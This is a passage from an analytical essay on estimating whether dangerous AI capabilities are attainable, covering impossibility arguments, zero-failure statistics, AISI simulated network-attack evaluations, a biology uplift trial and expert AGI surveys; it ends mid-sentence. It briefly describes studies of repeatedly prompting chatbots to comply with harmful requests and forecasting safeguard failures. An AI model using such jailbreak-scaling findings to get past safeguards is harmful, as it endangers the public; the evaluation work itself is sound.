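A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is correct. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure and almost all of the total risk.

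An impossibility proof is the special case in which P(X | A) is zero. Let X now be the claim that a capability is attainable. Only the second term remains:

P(attainable) = P(attainable | the proof is flawed) × P(the proof is flawed)

If the proof is flawed, the forecaster should usually return to roughly the credence they held before hearing it. Someone who started with a 20% weight on impossibility would then update as follows:

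| Chance that the proof is sound | New weight on impossibility |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.92% |

Even in the last row, the capability has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being attainable, which may be too high to ignore if it could kill millions of people.

The formula also applies to existence proofs, which lower the probability that a capability is impossible. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that AGI is impossible and thinks the argument from brains is 95% likely to be sound should lower that probability to 2.5%.

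To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations produce the answer. If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

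An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete, as nobody at the time knew about radioactive heating.

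The model is the weakest part of the arguments against AGI. The complexity theory behind the intractability theorem is solid, and Guerzhoy agrees that the proof works for arbitrary distributions. But the model assumes that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution, which is doubtful. A forecaster might be 99% confident in each of the theory and the calculations but only 5% confident in the model. The argument would then have about a 5% chance of being sound, and would raise a 20% probability of impossibility to 24%.

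Smalley's argument also depends on a model of what a molecular factory would have to contain. If the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, and such factories have a 30% chance of being impossible even if it is unsound, the probability that they are impossible is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%. These inputs are only illustrative, but someone who disagrees can say which of them is wrong.

Rates of ordinary mistakes are a rough guide to how confident anyone should be in a complicated argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, a 30-step argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

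These rates make extreme probabilities hard to defend. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That may be a fair result within the theory, but to hold it as a credence, one would also have to believe that the chance of an important error, multiplied by the chance of disaster given that error, is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

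Adding a second argument that does not depend on the first makes P(not A) smaller. If three independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in 8,000. Mangano and Steven Giddings did something like this for the collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to stop, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments against AGI often share the assumption that a machine must match or imitate a human, so adding another one reduces P(not A) much less.

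Some people object that this method can make anything look dangerous, since no argument can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. P(X | not A) therefore needs evidence of its own. If one argument against perpetual motion failed, that would not make perpetual motion likely, because the conservation of energy has so much other support.

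### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this problem with the world at stake. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller's calculations suggested that the heat of the explosion might start runaway nuclear fusion in the air. He consulted other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who concluded that it would not happen. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Bethe (1946) described the public's concern about such a chain reaction as well taken.

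In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report at Los Alamos. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. Such a fire would spread only if it heated each new region of air faster than that region cooled. The main heat loss comes from radiation given off by very hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

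The three physicists therefore compared the energy gained with the energy lost at each temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that practically every close collision produced a reaction, and that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of only about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

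They had two further reasons for confidence. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. That would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the part of the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even with such a bomb, the electrons would lose additional energy by colliding with particles of light.

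In the abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller said that this last effect would make a chain reaction in air impossible. They were more cautious in their final paragraph, where they called it "unreasonable" to expect the reaction to spread but acknowledged a distant possibility of the air burning in some less simple way. They also wanted more work on the subject, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The abstract gives roughly P(X | A), and the last paragraph is about P(not A).

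Suppose a reader in 1946 gave the argument that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. Even with such a flaw, ignition would probably still have been impossible. The flaw would have had to favour ignition and be large enough to use up the safety margin, and a bomb would still have had to heat enough air. If the chance of all this, given a serious flaw, was 1 in 1,000, the probability of ignition was 1 in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is 23,000 expected deaths. To bring the figure below 1,000, the reader would have needed a probability under about 1 in 2.3 million, and would have had to justify it with something other than that argument.

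Later work provided some of that justification. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked what it would take to set off a self-spreading nuclear explosion. They found no conditions under which the Earth's air or oceans could sustain one. An explosion could spread through the oceans only if they held 20 times as much deuterium as they do and a 20-million-megaton bomb set it off. Their analysis shares most of its nuclear physics with the 1946 report, so the two are not fully independent, but it covers a wider range of possible explosions.

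The survival of the atmosphere through hundreds of nuclear tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe the result if a test had ignited the air. The same problem affected the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the mistake in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year. But Ord and colleagues note that the original argument was important and that the experts who relied on it had missed the flaw.

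### How often claims of impossibility fail

A record of how often experts have wrongly called something impossible would help estimate P(A), but nobody seems to have compiled one from a fair sample. Popular lists contain only famous mistakes. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking moonshine, and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

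Such lists are biased partly because their compilers like a good story, but also because events can refute a claim of impossibility and can never confirm one. Suppose scientists made 1,000 such claims in 1900, that 50 were false, and that successes had exposed 20 of those by 2000. Anyone who studies only the claims that events have settled will find that experts were wrong 20 times out of 20. Someone who starts from all 1,000 claims will find a failure rate of 2%, which is below the true rate of 5% because 30 errors have yet to come to light. To count properly, a historian would have to collect the claims from sources of the time before looking up what happened.

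The rate surely also depends on the kind of claim. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built a working one in the 250 years since. The conservation of energy rules out every such machine, whatever its design. Rutherford was only judging known methods. Bombarding atoms with particles took more energy than it released, but he did not allow for a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others.

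In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the time, could not perform certain basic tasks, such as telling whether all the parts of a figure are connected. The proofs were correct. But Minsky and Papert also guessed that networks with more layers would be just as limited, and today's AI systems use networks with many layers. The first thing to check in a proof that AI cannot do something is therefore whether it assumes a restriction that developers can drop.

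## What failed tests and first successes show

Forecasters can use test results to update their prior probability that a capability is unattainable. Testers usually give a model the same task several times and count the successes. For a disputed capability, the count is often zero, and testers then usually calculate how high the probability of success could still be.

### The rule of three

If a single run succeeds with probability θ, all n runs fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. An upper limit for θ is the value at which this record would become surprising, by convention when its probability falls to 5%:

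(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the limit is about 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* proposes an alternative to the rule and cites a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients with a procedure without a disaster.

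With only ten runs, the shortcut gives 30%, slightly above the 25.9% from solving the equation exactly. A forecaster with a uniform prior gets 23.8%, because the prior acts like an eleventh failed run, so the probability that θ exceeds some value u after ten failures is (1 − u)¹¹.

The two limits are close but mean different things. The exact limit concerns the test: if θ were above 25.9%, ten failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Only the forecaster with a prior can claim to be 95% sure that θ is below the limit, and that claim depends heavily on the prior:

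| Prior | 95% upper limit after 10 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact limit) | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| Uniform | 23.8% | 2.9% |
| Half on impossibility, half uniform | 4.5% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, lower limit 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5% | 0.3% |

If a forecaster puts half the prior on impossibility, 18 failures reduce the probability that success is possible to 5%. From then on, the 95% limit is exactly 0, even though the forecaster still gives success some chance.

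*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using the available information instead. It also warns that people who adopt the upper limit to be cautious may regret it when they use that number in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. Suppose an attack needs three independent skills, and a model has failed ten tests of each. Multiplying the three upper limits of 25.9% gives a 1.7% chance that the model has all three skills. Multiplying the uniform prior's estimates, 1/12 each, gives 0.06%, which is 30 times lower.

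These limits don't help much in judging whether a capability is attainable. The rule of three gives an upper bound for θ but no lower bound, so ten failures are compatible with a success rate of either 20% or zero. The upper bound also applies only to the model tested, under the conditions of the test.

### When the test is at fault

Those conditions include elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much capability testers can miss when they tightly limit a model's tokens. The researchers gave models many more tokens than evaluations typically allow, let them submit repeated answers, and summarised the models' earlier work so that they could continue after running out of memory.

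On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores by 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount when the limit went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Scores on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks barely changed. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the highest limit, 50 million tokens.

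On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate ability more each year.

Failed tests are weaker evidence that a model is incapable if the set-up may have prevented success. Suppose a capable model would complete a task half the time under good conditions, but there is a 30% chance that something in the set-up prevents any success. If we ignore the set-up, a capable model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures multiply the odds that the model is incapable by 1,024. If we allow for the set-up, that chance is 0.3 + 0.7/1,024, or about 30%, and the odds rise only 3.3 times. A thousand more failures under the same conditions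 would add almost no evidence, while tests with a different prompt or budget would be far more informative.

It also helps to record why a run failed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) counts running out of tokens separately from giving a wrong answer. An unfinished run is a reason to raise the token limit, while a confident wrong answer is better evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Even perfect elicitation would only show what one model can do. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises in AISI's hacking suite. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The earlier models may really have lacked the ability, but their failures did not show that later models would lack it too.

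### Estimating very small success rates

Thousands of runs can distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, but ten cannot. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied what happens when a model makes many attempts at each problem, using existing results from two experiments. In one, a family of small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get leading chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests.

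On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the share of all problems still unsolved usually shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a small fraction of problems with tiny success rates can explain this. The easy problems are solved early, and the share still unsolved then depends on the problems that take thousands of attempts.

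They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows k⁻ᵇ in the long run only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. For a beta distribution, b is the number of virtual successes. If success rates were uniform, the unsolved share would fall as 1/k, as it does under Laplace's rule. But here the distribution describes a real collection of problems, so researchers can estimate b from data instead of choosing it.

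The curve of problems solved against number of attempts gives some evidence about whether any problems are impossible for a model. If a tenth of them were, the average share solved could never exceed 90%, and the curve would flatten there. A curve that keeps following a power law is therefore evidence against a large group of impossible problems, but it cannot rule out a small one. A problem with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of showing no successes in 10,000 attempts, which makes it hard to distinguish from an impossible problem.

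The statistical methods do not test for exact zeros either. Schaeffer and colleagues group together all rates too small to measure and fit a continuous curve through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) improved the predictions by fitting a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and by making more attempts at the hardest problems. But it assumes that every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and its data cannot measure rates below about 1 in 10,000. Neither study can therefore show whether any problem has a success rate of exactly zero.

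Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed much sooner than their method predicts.

Another approach doesn't require waiting for a success. A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write, and researchers can often read that probability directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to measure how likely each of many queries was to produce a specified harmful answer, even when that answer never appeared in a normal test. They then used the most dangerous queries in a small sample to estimate how dangerous the worst queries would be in a much larger set.

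Each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has dropped from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase would take it to 4.5, a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and one more would take it to about 3.4, or 4 in 10,000. A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore still reveal a risk of them after release.

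Jones and colleagues forecast misuse fairly accurately. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, and they made no forecasts for sets more than a thousand times the size of the sample.

A more basic limit on using the method to judge attainability is that the fitted curve cannot represent a behaviour with no chance of occurring, because zero has no logarithm. The experiments also mostly concerned information that the models probably had and had learned to withhold. The method can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but it cannot replace a test of whether a model could design something that nobody knows how to design.

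### The first completed network attack

Results on AISI's 32-step simulated attack show how quickly a record of failures can become obsolete. Before Mythos Preview, six models made a total of 40 runs at the full limit of 100 million tokens, and none finished. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

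A single finished run was enough to show that the capability is attainable, because no run could succeed if the capability were impossible. A forecaster who began with a 99.99% weight on impossibility must therefore drop it to 0, just like one who began with 10%. The two may still disagree about how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The Haldane prior also starts to give usable estimates after this first success.

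The success must be genuine, but a scoring program may contain a fault, or a model may find the answer somewhere it was not meant to look. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability is 99% likely to be impossible, and that a test would report a success 30% of the time if it is attainable. If the test would also falsely report a success 1% of the time when the capability is impossible, one reported success lowers the probability of impossibility only to 77%. If the false report rate is instead 1 in 10,000, the probability falls to about 3%. Anyone who started out very sceptical should therefore check the record of the run before changing their mind completely.

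McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, to exclude lucky successes. This is sensible for judging reliability, but even a lucky success shows that the task is attainable. Requiring a second success is less useful for ruling out scoring errors, because the same fault could easily produce a false result twice.

The network attack also shows why a forecaster should not pool the runs of different models. After 40 failures, the uniform prior gives a 1 in 42 chance that the next run succeeds and a 0.6% chance that at least three of the next ten do. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten runs. The calculation failed because it assumed the new model had the same θ as the earlier ones, when its θ was much higher.

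Pooling would have misled the forecaster again in May. With the three successes added, the pooled record is 3 in 50, which implies a 7.7% chance that the next run succeeds. Mythos Preview's own record implies 33%. That was also too low, because the newer version, which succeeded 60% of the time, was in effect a different model. AISI says that large jumps in ability do not always require a new release.

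Counting each model as a single trial works better. Six models had failed, so Laplace's rule gives the seventh a 1 in 8 chance of being able to finish. The estimate is crude because successive models are not equally able, but it is more realistic than 1 in 42, and testers cannot lower it by running an old model a hundred more times.

The success rules out only the claim that no AI system can complete this simulation. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start and set no penalty for triggering alarms. Breaking into a well-defended network is a separate capability, so the probability that no AI system can do it needs its own estimate, although the success should lower that estimate too.

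### The laboratory trial

A null result from an experiment with people should be read differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

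The trial's main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (a harmless stand-in). Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that AI help makes no difference, because success rates were so low that the trial could easily miss a real effect. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if AI had no effect, so on its own it favours "no effect" over "doubled" by only about 1.5 to 1. It is somewhat better evidence against a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting.

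Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining results from all five tasks in the study, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit, but it makes a fivefold benefit implausible for those models, those beginners and that amount of training.

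The trial shows even less about what is attainable. Nine participants completed the core tasks, so some beginners could do the work. The dispute is over whether AI can give beginners a large advantage, and the trial tested only models from mid-2025. Participants may also not have gotten the best performance from those models, since they had only four hours of training in how to use them and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that too little use doesn't explain the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

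The trial also tested separate tasks rather than a whole project, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Success would therefore not have shown that a beginner could do everything alone. A more experienced person might still gain something from AI even if the participants had failed.

### Whether partial progress is better evidence

Counting only completed attempts misses partial progress, as it did in the biology trial. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with AI. An exploratory analysis gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

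Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the network attack on average, so someone who had followed the step counts would have been less surprised by Mythos Preview.

Step counts can also mislead because steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose that the 32 steps came in a fixed order, that a model had the same chance of completing each one, and that a run ended at the first failure. An average of 16 steps would then require a 95.3% chance per step, and a model would finish the whole attack about 22% of the time (0.953³²). The chance of at least one finish in ten runs would be 91%, but Opus 4.6 had none. On the same assumptions, Mythos Preview should have finished 46% of the time, but it finished 30%. With so few runs, these gaps could be due to chance, but we would also expect them if some of the later steps were harder than the rest.

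The biology trial had a similar obstacle. The group with AI did worse at only one step, finishing the DNA assembly task. Chatbots gave useful instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Getting more people to the difficult part does not help much if the AI cannot help them through it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible but depends on what stopped them.

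Partial progress is more useful for predicting when a capability will arrive than for deciding whether it is attainable. A model might complete every calculation needed to design self-replicating molecular machinery and still fail because the chemistry does not work. Completing 31 of 32 steps is strong evidence that the whole task is possible, but only if the last step resembles the others. If several generations of models all stopped at the same step despite improving elsewhere, that would be evidence of a real barrier.

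Knowing where a run stopped can also keep a forecaster from counting a failure as evidence about a skill the run never tested. When Mythos Preview first failed AISI's simulation involving industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

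Testers can start some runs just after an obstacle to see whether a model can complete the remaining steps. If it does, any remaining doubt about whether the capability is attainable concerns the obstacle, and testers can use the rest of their runs on that.

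## How expert surveys handle the answer "never"

Forecasters who have no useful test results often take their starting probabilities from surveys of experts. An expert who thinks a capability may be impossible can influence the result only if the survey lets them say so. Some surveys ask for a date and accept "never" as an answer. Others fit the answers to a curve that must end at 100%, and some first ask whether the capability will ever arrive and then ask when.

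### A date or "never"

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents named the years by which they thought the probability of such machines would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

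Of the 170 respondents, two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Ticking the box for 90% doesn't mean that the machines are impossible. Someone who is 85% sure that they will arrive eventually should tick it, because the probability never gets as high as 90%. If everyone who ticked "never" for a lower probability also ticked it for the higher ones, the answers show roughly how much weight each person gave to "never":

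| "Never" ticked for | People | Implied probability of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0 to 10% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10 to 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50 to 90% |
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90 to 100% |

The average is 4% using the lowest value in each row and 18% using the highest. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so fear of a collapse of civilisation gave them no reason to tick "never".

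Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly changes the median for the 50% question. But counting the 28 "never" answers to the 90% question as later than any date would move that question's median to about the 60th percentile of the dates given.

Other surveys ask people to choose one of several periods, which reveals less. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 25% chose "never" and 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that superintelligence was impossible might have picked either answer, depending on how they divided the other 60% among the periods.

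A recent poll found far fewer people who thought AGI was impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Four (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved, while 22.3% said it already exists. The difference from Etzioni's result is not reliable evidence of a trend, because he asked different people about a more demanding capability.

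About half of the Cybernews respondents (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so most of those who doubted current methods still thought AGI was attainable. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes an AAAI survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging one route to AGI, so their answers don't show how many thought every route would fail.

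### Curves that must reach 100%

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the participants give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. A gamma curve has two parameters and rises from 0% towards 100%.

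Suppose a respondent gives a 25% chance that machines will be able to do every task within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 48% within 40. One gamma curve passes through all three points, then reaches 69% after 100 years, 85% after 200 and 99.9% after 1,000. But the respondent may have thought there was a 40% chance that no machine could ever do every task, in which case the probability should never exceed 60%. The three answers are consistent with either view, but fitting a gamma curve to them treats the eventual arrival of such machines as certain.

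Someone who thinks the probability will never exceed 60% has no correct answer to the question of when it will reach 90%. They must leave it blank or make up a number. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. Since 85% of the answers were 200 years or less, the rest must have averaged more than five million years. Some of these very large answers may have been attempts to say "never".

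Adamczewski also tested whether the shape of the curve matters. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it often can't match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. Other standard curves also made little difference.

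This is reassuring about forecasts for the next few decades, but it does not test the assumption that success is certain eventually. The flexible curves are also distributions over dates, so they must reach 100%. Testing it would require curves that can level off below 100%, and questions about dates distant enough to show whether they do.

The way Adamczewski combined the experts' curves mattered much more than their shape:

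| Question and method, 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The date of 2843 reflects a minority who gave very low probabilities even for distant centuries. Averaging the forecasts includes their doubts, while taking the median can remove them. If a fifth of experts were certain that a capability was impossible and the rest were certain it would arrive by 2100, the mean probability for 2100 would be 80% and the median would be 100%. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. The mean is better for estimating the probability that a capability is impossible.

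He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one expert answers 0% and nobody answers 100%, the group's forecast becomes 0%, whatever the others answer. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so the method was unusable without first changing their answers. Lindley's advice against probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 therefore applies to groups as well as individuals.

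The latest round of the AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the 1,580 usable answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 56-year gap between the two forecasts is hard to justify, since an occupation is made up of tasks. It shows that a small change of wording can matter far more than the type of curve.

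Readers often see only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks.

### First whether, then when

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters. Most of these superforecasters qualified by being among the most accurate 2% in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does.

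Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median probability of AGI as 80%. If AGI does happen, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

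Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Probability, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. The institute's heading omits the condition and gives the median forecast as AGI by 2050, which a reader could easily mistake for a 50% overall chance by then.

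The 40% is only approximate because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose a panel has three experts:

| Expert | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

With different answers, the error can go the other way. If the three experts gave 99%, 80% and 60% for "before 2100", and 50%, 90% and 10% for the conditional question, the medians would again be 80% and 50%. But the median of their overall forecasts would be 49.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median.

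The remaining 20% covers other possibilities besides AGI being impossible. AGI might arrive after 2100, or a war or a ban might prevent anyone from building it. A system might also have the abilities but cost too much to run, or most panelists might refuse to call it AGI. An expert who gives 80% can therefore hardly put the probability that AGI is unattainable above 20%, which is also the top of the range that Davidson reserved for impossibility.

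The forecasting website Metaculus collects probability distributions over dates, and question writers can leave the upper end of the date range open. Forecasters can then put some probability beyond the last date, but that share combines "later" with "never". If the upper end is closed, they can't express either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, so even an open range may not capture what sceptics think.

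### Surveys about dangerous capabilities

Few surveys ask whether a specific hazardous capability is possible at all, but Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which can then repeat the process with little human help. According to Playtech, 26.2% of respondents thought AI could already do this, and 2.9% (three people) thought it never would.

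Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and reached a similar result. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

The choice of respondents can affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible is less likely to spend a career trying to build it. But the AI Impacts surveys may also have the opposite bias, because they find respondents through published papers, and researchers at the leading companies now publish less.

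Surveys of AI risk usually ask about harm rather than whether a capability is attainable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 types of risk, including dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

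A single probability of this kind can conceal very different opinions. Three experts might all give a 3% chance that a new capability will cause a catastrophe by 2030:

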